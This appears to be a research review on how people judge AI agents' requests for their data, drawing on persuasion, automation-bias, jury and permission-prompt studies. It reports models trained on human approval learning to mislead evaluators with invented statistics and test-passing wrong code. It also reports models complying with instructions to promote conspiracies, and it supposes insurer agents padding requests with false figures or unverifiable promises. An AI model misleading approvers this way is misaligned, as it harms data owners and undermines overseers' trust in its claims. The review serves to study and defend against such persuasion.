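The participants in Jones and colleagues' human comparison faced ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with stronger human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. Discussions in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. Policy opinions have no right answer, so listeners' accuracy can't be compared with guessing. The baseline was a chat with an AI about a neutral subject.

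Relative to that baseline, AI moved listeners by an average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Randomly chosen laypeople moved listeners by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, moved listeners by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In the third experiment, professional canvassers moved listeners by 6.9 points.

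The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

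Listeners seemed largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). This suggests that an insurer's agent could make its case more persuasive to the traveller by adding more figures, whether or not they are true. A length limit, such as the short binding message that CIBA recommends, would make this less effective, but it would also weaken honest justifications.

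Changing a political opinion by a few points is very different from deciding to release medical records. The fourth experiment came closer to a real decision, because listeners could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21.3 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. Donating pennies to a well-known charity is still much less risky than sending prescriptions to an insurer.

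Among the people who returned five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading would offer little protection when someone is approving a data request, because an approver who is convinced for only a few minutes can still release the data.

### Training on human approval

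The advisers in these experiments followed instructions to persuade. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment on whether a model might learn to mislead people without being told to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then favours outputs with high predicted ratings. The researchers compared what evaluators accepted before and after this kind of training.

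In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long text was right. They could consult the text and a model's answer and argument. In the other, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. Someone guessing at random would accept half of the wrong outputs in either task.

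After the models were trained, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' accuracy barely improved. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and they contradicted themselves less often. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

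Later work has weakened the conclusion about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the texts very short. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained did not have the information it needed to answer. The model that scored its arguments did not see the text at all, so it could reward them only for sounding plausible. Wen and colleagues said that such limits were part of the design, because real reviewers also lack time and information.

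In one version of the reading task, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll restored the full texts and switched to a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of the model gaming its score. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain a model on the programming task. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it is still good evidence about the evaluators, who accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers even though they were not novices and had the source in front of them.

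The critics also accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions. A company that trained its requesting agent on how often people approve its requests would create the same incentive. The approver would usually have no source text to check, unlike the readers in Wen and colleagues' study.

### Where people do catch bad arguments

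The highest scores come from two pilots described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. A New York University team hired five people with no programming experience to judge arguments about code. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output the program would produce. In each session, called a consultancy, a single AI argued for one of the outputs, and the judges could question it and use a search engine. The AI argued for the correct output half the time, and guessing would also have been right half the time. The judges were right in 10 out of 10 consultancies in the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo, and 9 out of 10 in the second, which used Claude 3 Opus and harder programs.

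Some judges worked through the code themselves. Others noticed that the AI contradicted itself or wouldn't answer a direct question. One caught it claiming that 14 is less than 5. Another became suspicious when it defended an impossible output by citing the program's "metaphorical" meaning. The search engine helped little, because the judges rarely used it and often didn't know what to search for.

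The team did not take this as good news about human judgement, and dropped the project in that form. It had wanted to study people facing an AI that could exploit their ignorance, but the models weren't good enough at arguing for wrong answers. Claude 3 Opus refused when its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on the harder programs even the models defending the right answer made many mistakes. The scores would have been imprecise anyway, because there were only 20 consultancies.

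Newer models have removed much of that obstacle. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to defend a falsehood, it still gave up its position in some conversations. It did so more than half the time when it had to claim that a sourdough starter doubling daily would reach half its ten-day size on day five (the right answer is day nine). GPT-5 did not give up once in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed the most troublesome questions by then, but on the remaining ones GPT-4.5 had still given up in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a falsehood.

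Better evidence that people can resist an AI's wrong answers comes from logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, where readers can follow the reasoning on the page. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only an AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an AI explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, compared with 20% for guessing among the LSAT's usual five options. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, but here the explanation helped them both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

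The traveller can't check the insurer's figures that way. A justification based on the insurer's published rules, with the relevant passage attached, would be more like an LSAT question.

A warning might also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short texts explaining that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, and that someone may have prompted them to persuade. One version also revealed which side the AI had been told to argue. The designers of a gate would need to know whether such warnings make people more discerning or just more suspicious, since general suspicion would raise the false refusal rate along with the catch rate.

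In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The study measured changes in belief on a 100-point scale rather than accuracy, so its results can't be compared with guessing. In the first experiment, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than those against it.

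Very large changes in belief, however, were more common when the AI argued for the truth. When it argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. A person approving a data request would need to receive such a correction before giving approval.

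When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. It remained somewhat persuasive by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. The traveller cannot control which model the insurer uses or what instructions that model has.

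The most encouraging result is that arguments for the theory changed what people were willing to post less than arguments against it did. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After arguments for it, that proportion rose by at most 8.8 points with any of the models, even where belief had risen by 20 points or more. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about spreading something that might be false, partly because it could damage their reputation. Approving a data request is usually private, so a traveller who might send an insurer the wrong prescriptions lacks that reputational reason to be careful.

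## Why the judgement goes wrong

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes by which a message can persuade people. On the central route, people examine the reasons in the message, and strong reasons persuade them more than weak ones. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues that are easier to judge, such as the source's reputation or the number of arguments. People take the central route only if they are both motivated to think about the message and able to follow it.

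Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, describe a test of motivation that Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague published in 1981. Participants heard a case for making final-year students sit comprehensive exams. Some believed that a prestigious education commission had prepared it, and others believed that a high-school class had. When the proposal mattered little to participants personally, the source's standing strongly affected their opinion. When it concerned them, the quality of the arguments affected their opinion and the source made no difference.

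By this account, the traveller in the insurance example should at least try to weigh the reasons, because the prescriptions are the traveller's own. An employee approving requests for customers' records has less at stake. But even a motivated traveller can't check the insurer's statistics, and the model predicts that a reader who can't check an argument will judge it by surface signs.

### Length, confidence and polish

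In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested two such signs, length and expressed confidence. Across two experiments, 301 participants each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were trivia, and others came from high school to professional exams. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the exam questions themselves.

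The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

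In the second experiment, the researchers prompted the models for long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People trusted short explanations more than bare statements, and long ones most. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones; they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that much of the AI's advantage in political conversations came from how much it said.

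The confidence an answer expressed also strongly affected whether people believed it. They believed answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. When the researchers kept only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But an insurer's agent requesting the prescriptions can write "we are certain" whatever its internal probability.

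A model's stated confidence can also make people surer of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, a 2025 experiment with 1,364 participants, some people answered questions, saw a model's answer with its stated confidence, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their confidence in their own answers rose more, from 69% to 85%, so they ended up more overconfident than before. Flattery and a good track record, which helped the advisers in Jones and colleagues' study, can also win trust without improving the argument.

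*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people accept automated advice more readily, but found no study that had tested this directly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined whether good writing by a language model indicates that the model believes its case. To establish four models' positions on 145 disputed questions, mostly moral dilemmas, they asked each question several times in different words. The models then argued both for and against their own positions.

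When GPT-5 compared arguments that a model had written for and against its own position, it rated those against as clearer and more relevant. They also tended to cite more evidence. Yet a second AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sided more often with models that argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying might produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt how far the comparison holds. Haiku's own opinions may also explain part of the result, since it chose the same side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials of a question, whoever was arguing. The raters were AIs and the questions had no right answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about human approvers, but it does give a reason not to assume that a polished justification is sincere.

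### Technical language and missing control groups

Cooper and colleagues tested technical language separately from length. They showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a trial about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had caused a worker's cancer. The worker's expert gave the same evidence in either plain or technical language, in almost the same number of words. The technical version listed "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy" where the plain one mentioned diseases of the liver and immune system. The worker's expert also had either an impressive record, with prestigious degrees and 45 articles, or a more modest one. The other side's expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language.

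| Language of the worker's expert | Credentials | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | impressive | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | impressive | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | modest | 83% | 70% |

Stronger credentials helped the expert only when the language was technical. With plain language, modest credentials appeared to work better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jargon seems to have made jurors rely on credentials because they could not assess the content. It was not persuasive in itself, since people in a pilot test found the technical and plain versions about equally convincing.

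Each version had only 12 to 16 jurors. With technical language, the verdicts were about 11 of 12 jurors in one version and 10 of 16 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce, although the paper reports it as highly significant. The probability estimates are stronger evidence. Jurors remembered about seven in ten of the facts in a later test, so a traveller who can repeat the insurer's figures may not have evaluated them.

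Plain language helps only if readers can recognise a bad argument when they understand the words. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, an experiment from 2010, 223 adults eligible for jury service read a case in which an expert described a study of witness memory. They rated the evidence lower when the study had no control (comparison) group, but not when it had a confound, another difference between the groups that could explain the result, or when the experimenter's expectations could have biased the result. The insurer's statistics do have a comparison group, since they compare people whose medication changed with everyone else. But they may have a confound, the kind of flaw these readers missed, because people whose medication changed may also be older.

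Legal training does not solve the problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera describes a study in which the quality of an expert's research did not affect judges' decisions about admitting it. Lawyers who read the same materials were suspicious of everything, and 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, however good the research was. As approvers, these lawyers would have a high catch rate but a false refusal rate nearly as high.

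People also misread statistics. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes the "prosecutor's fallacy". For example, if a random person's DNA has a 1% chance of matching a crime-scene sample, people tend to conclude that a defendant whose DNA matches is 99% likely to be guilty. This ignores all the other evidence in the case. The insurer claims that a one-year record misses 40% of the customers whose medication changed twice. The traveller could make a similar mistake and take this to mean a 40% chance that the insurer would misjudge them.

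Real juries seem to do better than these experiments suggest. Jurors in Arizona may question witnesses, and in 50 civil trials there they asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% of the questions concerned credentials or experience, while a third were about causes. A classic American study found that judges would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of cases, and judges and juries do not disagree more often in complex trials. Hans finds this somewhat reassuring, but notes that judges may understand the science no better than jurors do.

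But attention to content doesn't guarantee a good decision. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had 32 mock juries of six people choose between an expert with sound research and one with flawed research. The juries devoted 80% of their comments about the experts to the content of the testimony, yet only 13 of the 32 agreed on the verdict that the sound research supported. Half of the juries had heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker research, and the rest had heard only about matters such as credentials and pay. Before discussing the case, jurors who had heard about the flaws averaged 16.3 on a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one), compared with 15.3 for the others.

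Jurors also get help that most approvers lack. Two sides argue, a judge decides which experts may testify, and the jurors can discuss the evidence together. Even so, in an asbestos trial Hans describes, the jury awarded damages to every plaintiff as if all of them would become as ill as the worst affected, because the defence had called nobody to explain that the disease varies.

In one way the traveller approving a request has an easier task than a juror, because the traveller can refuse without deciding who is right. The jury research is therefore a good guide to how people handle the technical claim that a purpose requires certain data, but not to whether the owner of the data wants to share them.

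### Prior beliefs and effort

Readers also judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. In an early study that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, only one of which found that it deters crime. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing, and reading both made the two sides disagree more. Knowledge does not reliably prevent this bias. Another study found that people with more scientific knowledge were more biased in assessing evidence about climate change. A traveller may therefore reject a sound argument because they already think insurers collect too much data, or accept a poor one because they expect forms to be intrusive.

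A requesting agent might also exploit what it knows about the approver. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge leaned against their own position, the models often chose to argue for the judge's side. An insurer's agent cannot reverse its request in that way, but it could choose the reason a particular traveller is most likely to accept.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied whether people who have seen an AI's answer can still check it fairly. They gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated the probability of each option, then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

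Researching the question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. They ended up with the right answer only 73% to 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted everything GPT-4 wrote. Giving them a list of research questions suggested by GPT-4 did not help.

Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Hahn and Oaksford's account of missing evidence implies that this is a good reason only if the search would probably have found a contradiction if one existed. A layperson searching for 20 minutes about surgery may easily miss one. The traveller could make the same mistake after searching for the insurer's statistics and finding only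 general articles about heart disease and travel.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but everyone in their experiment saw the AI's answer before doing any research, so the results can't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the difficulty of the subjects. Someone who can't settle a question independently does quite well by deferring to an adviser they know is right three times in four. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy also explains an earlier experiment, in which people working with a model did better on factual questions than either did alone. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred on the others. An approver who always deferred to the requesting agent would approve every request.

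Effort affects judgement even when checking requires no special knowledge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check what they believed were an AI's readings of carbon dioxide emissions from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a reading as wrong accepted more wrong readings than those who did not. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, measured a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

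Many gates make it quicker to approve a request than to negotiate it. The traveller can approve with one tap, but asking for a shorter record or a better explanation takes several minutes. Replacing a simple refusal with the option to negotiate could therefore produce more approvals.

### Deference to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no warning. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the algorithm is more reliable.

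A traveller who accepts false statistics from the insurer's agent makes an error of commission. The traveller might also make an error of omission, by assuming that the health-records agent would have flagged anything suspicious and approving the request because it did not. This second error may be easier to make, since the traveller has reason to be wary of the insurer's agent but normally trusts the health-records agent. The prompt comes from that trusted agent, even though it may only have passed on the request.

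Estimates of the strength of automation bias vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

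Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 experiment in pathology, recorded 560 assessments of whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. Medical experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of them, about 7%. The rate was higher among assessments where the AI was wrong, since the 560 include those where it was right. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts had made their own estimate before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less likely to follow wrong advice.

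Participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment also answered before seeing any advice. They had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice. The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both percentages again include trials with correct advice in the total. People rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

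The researchers also varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. Members of the public changed their answer 12.1% of the time for the AI and 11.1% for the human, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the gap was even smaller for the cadets. At least in this task, people deferred to human advice about as much as to AI advice. Labelling a request as coming from an AI might do little to make approvers more careful.

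The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the public ignored this information. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds against 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. The data on the public also date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

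The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people also defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check. This suggests that the approver of a technical request, who can check very little of it, is likely to defer to the machine.

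### What design can fix

Designers could remove several of these causes. They could limit the length of a justification, strip out expressions of confidence and require plain language. The prompt could show what the agent is requesting before it shows the argument, and ask the approver for a first impression. It could make refusing as easy as approving, and state that the holding agent has not checked the requester's claims. Nobody appears to have tested these changes together at a real approval step, but each addresses an influence that the experiments found or suggested.

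Such changes would make approvers less overconfident but not necessarily better judges. When Steyvers and colleagues removed the explanations, people trusted the answers less but were still barely better than chance at telling which ones were right. When participants overruled the model on exam questions, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. They were sceptical but lacked the knowledge to judge the answers, so they replaced some right ones with wrong ones.

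The lack of knowledge is the one problem that rewording cannot fix. In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand asked how jurors could decide between experts when the court needed those experts because the jurors lacked their knowledge. The traveller has the same difficulty with a single expert, who works for the insurer, and would still have it even if the traveller were perfectly unbiased.

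## What people decide when an AI agent asks for data

Most participants in the experiments so far had to judge whether a claim was true, without giving away anything of their own. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the traveller's in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 203 people in the United States what an AI agent should be allowed to share about them.

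Participants imagined training a personal assistant to handle tasks such as booking a flight. They picked the data they thought a task would need, and answered 20 permission questions. Each question had four possible answers: always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, and never share. In five of the questions, the assistant asked for some data that the task did not need. Every question came with a warning to be careful, because the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

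The researchers could therefore compare what participants believed a task needed with what it did need.

| The task needed the data | The participant thought it did | Shared | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 89% | 11% |
| yes | no | 67% | 33% |
| no | yes | 78% | 22% |
| no | no | 38% | 62% |

Participants refused to share unneeded data about 62% of the time when they recognised that the data were unneeded, but only about 22% of the time when they wrongly thought the data were necessary. If people approving agents' requests behaved the same way, those who misjudged what the task required would refuse almost two thirds fewer unneeded requests. An agent that requests more data than it needs has a strong incentive to cause that misjudgement, and it can use its justification to do so.

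The comparison shows only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people their beliefs. The data that participants misjudged may also have been less sensitive than the data they judged correctly. Wu and colleagues interpret the 78% as a sign that many people believe the agent even when it is wrong. But the agent gave no reasons, so participants may have misunderstood the task instead.

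No participant decided appropriately for every data type they saw, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of them. About 97% shared unneeded data at least once, and about 91% withheld data that a task needed.

Participants' decisions varied widely with the kind of data. They withheld their Social Security number in 46.3% of cases where the task needed it, and handled meeting details appropriately in 98.4% of cases. But they shared a "workspace name", a label used in the office chat program Slack, without need in 88.9% of cases. The researchers suggest that people were unsure whether the task needed it. People may therefore scrutinise a request for something vague and harmless-sounding less than a request for a passport, even if the vague item reveals more than they realise.

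These scores measure only whether the task needed the data, and people may reasonably refuse to share data even when a task needs it. Over a third of those who withheld their Social Security number had said they worried about financial privacy, which suggests that at least some of them meant to refuse. Some people who shared a workspace name may not have cared who knew it. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often people acted against their own wishes. It is harder to argue that people were acting as they wished when they wrongly thought the task required the data.

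Participants chose "always share" for 48.9% of requests in health and fitness, more than in any other area except entertainment (55.6%), and for only 22.2% in finance. The health requests came from tools such as a hospital booking service and a fitness tracker, which people expect to receive health data. The same people might have answered differently if an insurer had asked for the traveller's prescriptions.

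The scenarios were imaginary, so no real data were at risk. The researchers used descriptions of the tools to decide what data each task needed. They also asked about privacy first, which they expected to make participants more cautious, so people at an ordinary prompt may be less careful. Above all, participants had no written justification to weigh. One might have corrected some of their mistakes about what data a task needed, or caused more if it was misleading.

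### What people say they do

People describe themselves as fairly strict when AI agents ask for permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Most (61.7%) said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data.

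Wu and colleagues' participants shared even their Social Security number in more than half of the cases where a task needed it. This doesn't contradict the survey result, because the survey asked different people different questions. But it's easier to say "never" to a general survey question than when refusing means the tax return doesn't get done. In Yan's comparison of permission designs for agents, people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the task authorised.

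The survey also suggests that habits from programming could mislead people who approve data requests. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other kinds of permission, and 76.6% looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This makes sense when the main danger is that an agent will wreck a project, but when an insurer's agent asks for someone's prescriptions, the harm comes from letting it read them.

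### Requests that come with a reason

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the justification in a data request between agents. The nearest evidence comes from smartphone apps, which have asked users for access to data for well over a decade.

Early Android apps listed the access they wanted before the user installed them. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, Benton, Camp and Garg found these lists ineffective, even with an extra warning. Participants were strongly influenced by how many people had already downloaded an app when deciding whether to install it. But when participants in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) learned what their apps were doing, 80% judged at least one request inappropriate during a week of normal phone use. The researchers recommended asking at the moment of use in some cases, and briefly explaining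 why the app needed the data.

Many apps now give such explanations, and people who see them approve more often. *SCOPE* (2026) cites research in which users were 12% more likely to grant permission when they were given a reason. In a field study reported by Cao (2020), which followed 1,780 Android users in ten countries for 30 days on their own phones, people refused requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one. They were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. These results don't show whether the extra approvals were wise. Developers can write whatever they like in these explanations, and *SCOPE* describes real iPhone prompts whose vague or misleading wording confused users about what they were permitting.

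In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) studied the wording of requests. They split explanations from popular Android apps into parts and recombined these into 320 requests. Each of the 960 participants allowed or denied four requests, for access to their camera, location, microphone and storage.

The plainest version gave almost no reason, for example "Without storage permission, the app cannot work correctly." A typical participant had about a 64% chance of granting the permission (odds of 1.76 to 1). Giving a specific reason instead, such as scanning documents, made people feel better informed but did not significantly change their decisions. Adding "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" multiplied the odds by 1.43, which would raise 64% to about 72%. Participants had no evidence that this promise was true. A reminder that they could change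 the permission later multiplied the odds by 1.28. Saying "We would like" access did worse than an impersonal statement that the app needed it, perhaps because the polite wording made the permission sound optional.

Pointing people to a privacy policy on the company's website also made them feel better informed, even though the prompt contained no link or further information. A traveller's feeling that they understood a request is therefore poor evidence that the request explained anything.

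The finding on data promises is the most worrying of these results for a gate, because the traveller can't check what the recipient will do after the release. An insurer's agent could add a promise to delete the prescriptions once it has calculated the price, and this might win more approvals than a better explanation of why it needs them. Elbitar and colleagues advise developers to include such a promise only if it is true and legally binding, and want app stores to verify it.

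The study's participants were imagining a new app, and the requests were only a sentence or two long. None contained statistics or a chain of reasoning, and the decisions could not be scored because there was no right answer. The study shows that unverified wording can change what people allow, but it is unknown how much a page of actuarial argument would change it.

### Managers who approve access to company data

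Approving requests for other people's records closely resembles an access review, in which an organisation checks whether its staff still need the access they have. Laws and industry rules require many organisations to do this regularly. Department heads and other managers go through a list of who has access and confirm or revoke each entry.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the authorisations they examined. Ten specialists interviewed for the paper estimated that 22.8% of authorisations in medium-sized and large organisations are excessive. If that estimate held for the company in the case, its reviewers caught at most about 5% of the excessive authorisations. The estimate is an informed guess about organisations in general, so the true share could be well above or below this.

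Managers rubber-stamp access reviews for mostly mundane reasons. Large organisations may have to review hundreds of thousands of authorisations. Managers often can't tell from the name of a role or permission what it allows, and when unsure they tend to leave access in place. The reviews are also frequent and are not the managers' main job. A wrong revocation may stop a colleague from working that week, whereas the harm from a wrong approval may never come, or may come years later and not be traced to anyone.

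People do much better when they can look up the answer. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of an invented marketing department and 160 authorisations to review. Half were excessive, and the page contained enough information to judge every authorisation. The published averages imply that students revoked about 76% of the excessive authorisations and about 12% of the legitimate ones.

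That is a long way from 5%, but the lookup page was only one of the differences. The students had far fewer decisions to make than many real reviewers, had no colleagues who would complain, and saw so many excessive authorisations that the pattern was hard to miss. The experiment still shows that ordinary reviewers can judge reasonably well whether a request matches a written rule. There is no lookup page for checking the insurer's claim about heart medication, but a company could write one that states which records each kind of outside agent may have.

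The researchers also tested preset answers. Some students saw every authorisation already marked "accept", others saw "reject", and the rest had to choose for themselves. Both presets saved time. The "reject" preset lowered the share of authorisations that students accepted from 57.8% to 51.8%, but did not improve their judgement. They revoked slightly fewer excessive authorisations and more legitimate ones than the group without a preset. A default of refusal might therefore block more requests overall without blocking more of the excessive ones.

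If an approver does nothing about a new request, the data stay where they are, whereas doing nothing in an access review usually leaves existing access in place. Approvers could therefore be less likely to rubber-stamp new requests, unless a customer or colleague is waiting for the answer.

### Which requests reach a person

Approvers can stop only the requests they are shown, and software often decides which ones those are. Wu and colleagues built a model to make this decision by predicting what a person would choose. It combines a language model, which is given the person's past decisions, with a recommendation-system technique based on what people with similar histories chose.

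The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its high-confidence predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of requests, so the person would still have to decide the rest.

A prediction counted as correct if it matched the participant's own choice. The test used 7,563 decisions from 181 people and counted only "always share" and "never share" answers. About 69% of these were "always share", so a program that approved everything would have scored the same. With no record of a person's past decisions, the model scored 66.9%. Adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Even with the full record, it would have shared 15.2% of the data that participants had marked "never share".

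A model that predicted people's decisions perfectly could still judge requests badly, because it would repeat their bad habits. If someone habitually shares their workspace name for no reason, the model would share it too. The model was also least accurate where people disagreed most. It correctly predicted only 59.1% of decisions about payment details, mostly because it withheld details that people were willing to share.

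Asking people about their attitudes is a poor substitute for watching what they decide. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) asked nine language models to predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including Wu and colleagues'. The models were given each person's experience with AI, stated views on privacy and, where available, age and education, but none of the decisions they had to predict. The best model matched 40.4% of people's answers. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this was a harder test than choosing between "always" and "never". Stated attitudes alone were often not the best guide, because people who say they worry about privacy may still share their data. If a traveller ticks "very concerned about privacy" when setting up the health-records agent, that answer is therefore limited evidence of which requests they would approve.

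The holding agent can also answer a request without asking anyone, and several benchmarks test how well agents keep private information from one another. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) had groups of three to seven agents negotiate 200 tasks, such as an agreement to connect renewable energy to a power grid. Each agent had private facts that affected the outcome. In one condition its instructions listed the facts it must not reveal, and in the other it had to infer them.

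| Model | Private facts leaked, told which were private | Private facts leaked, not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 35.1% |
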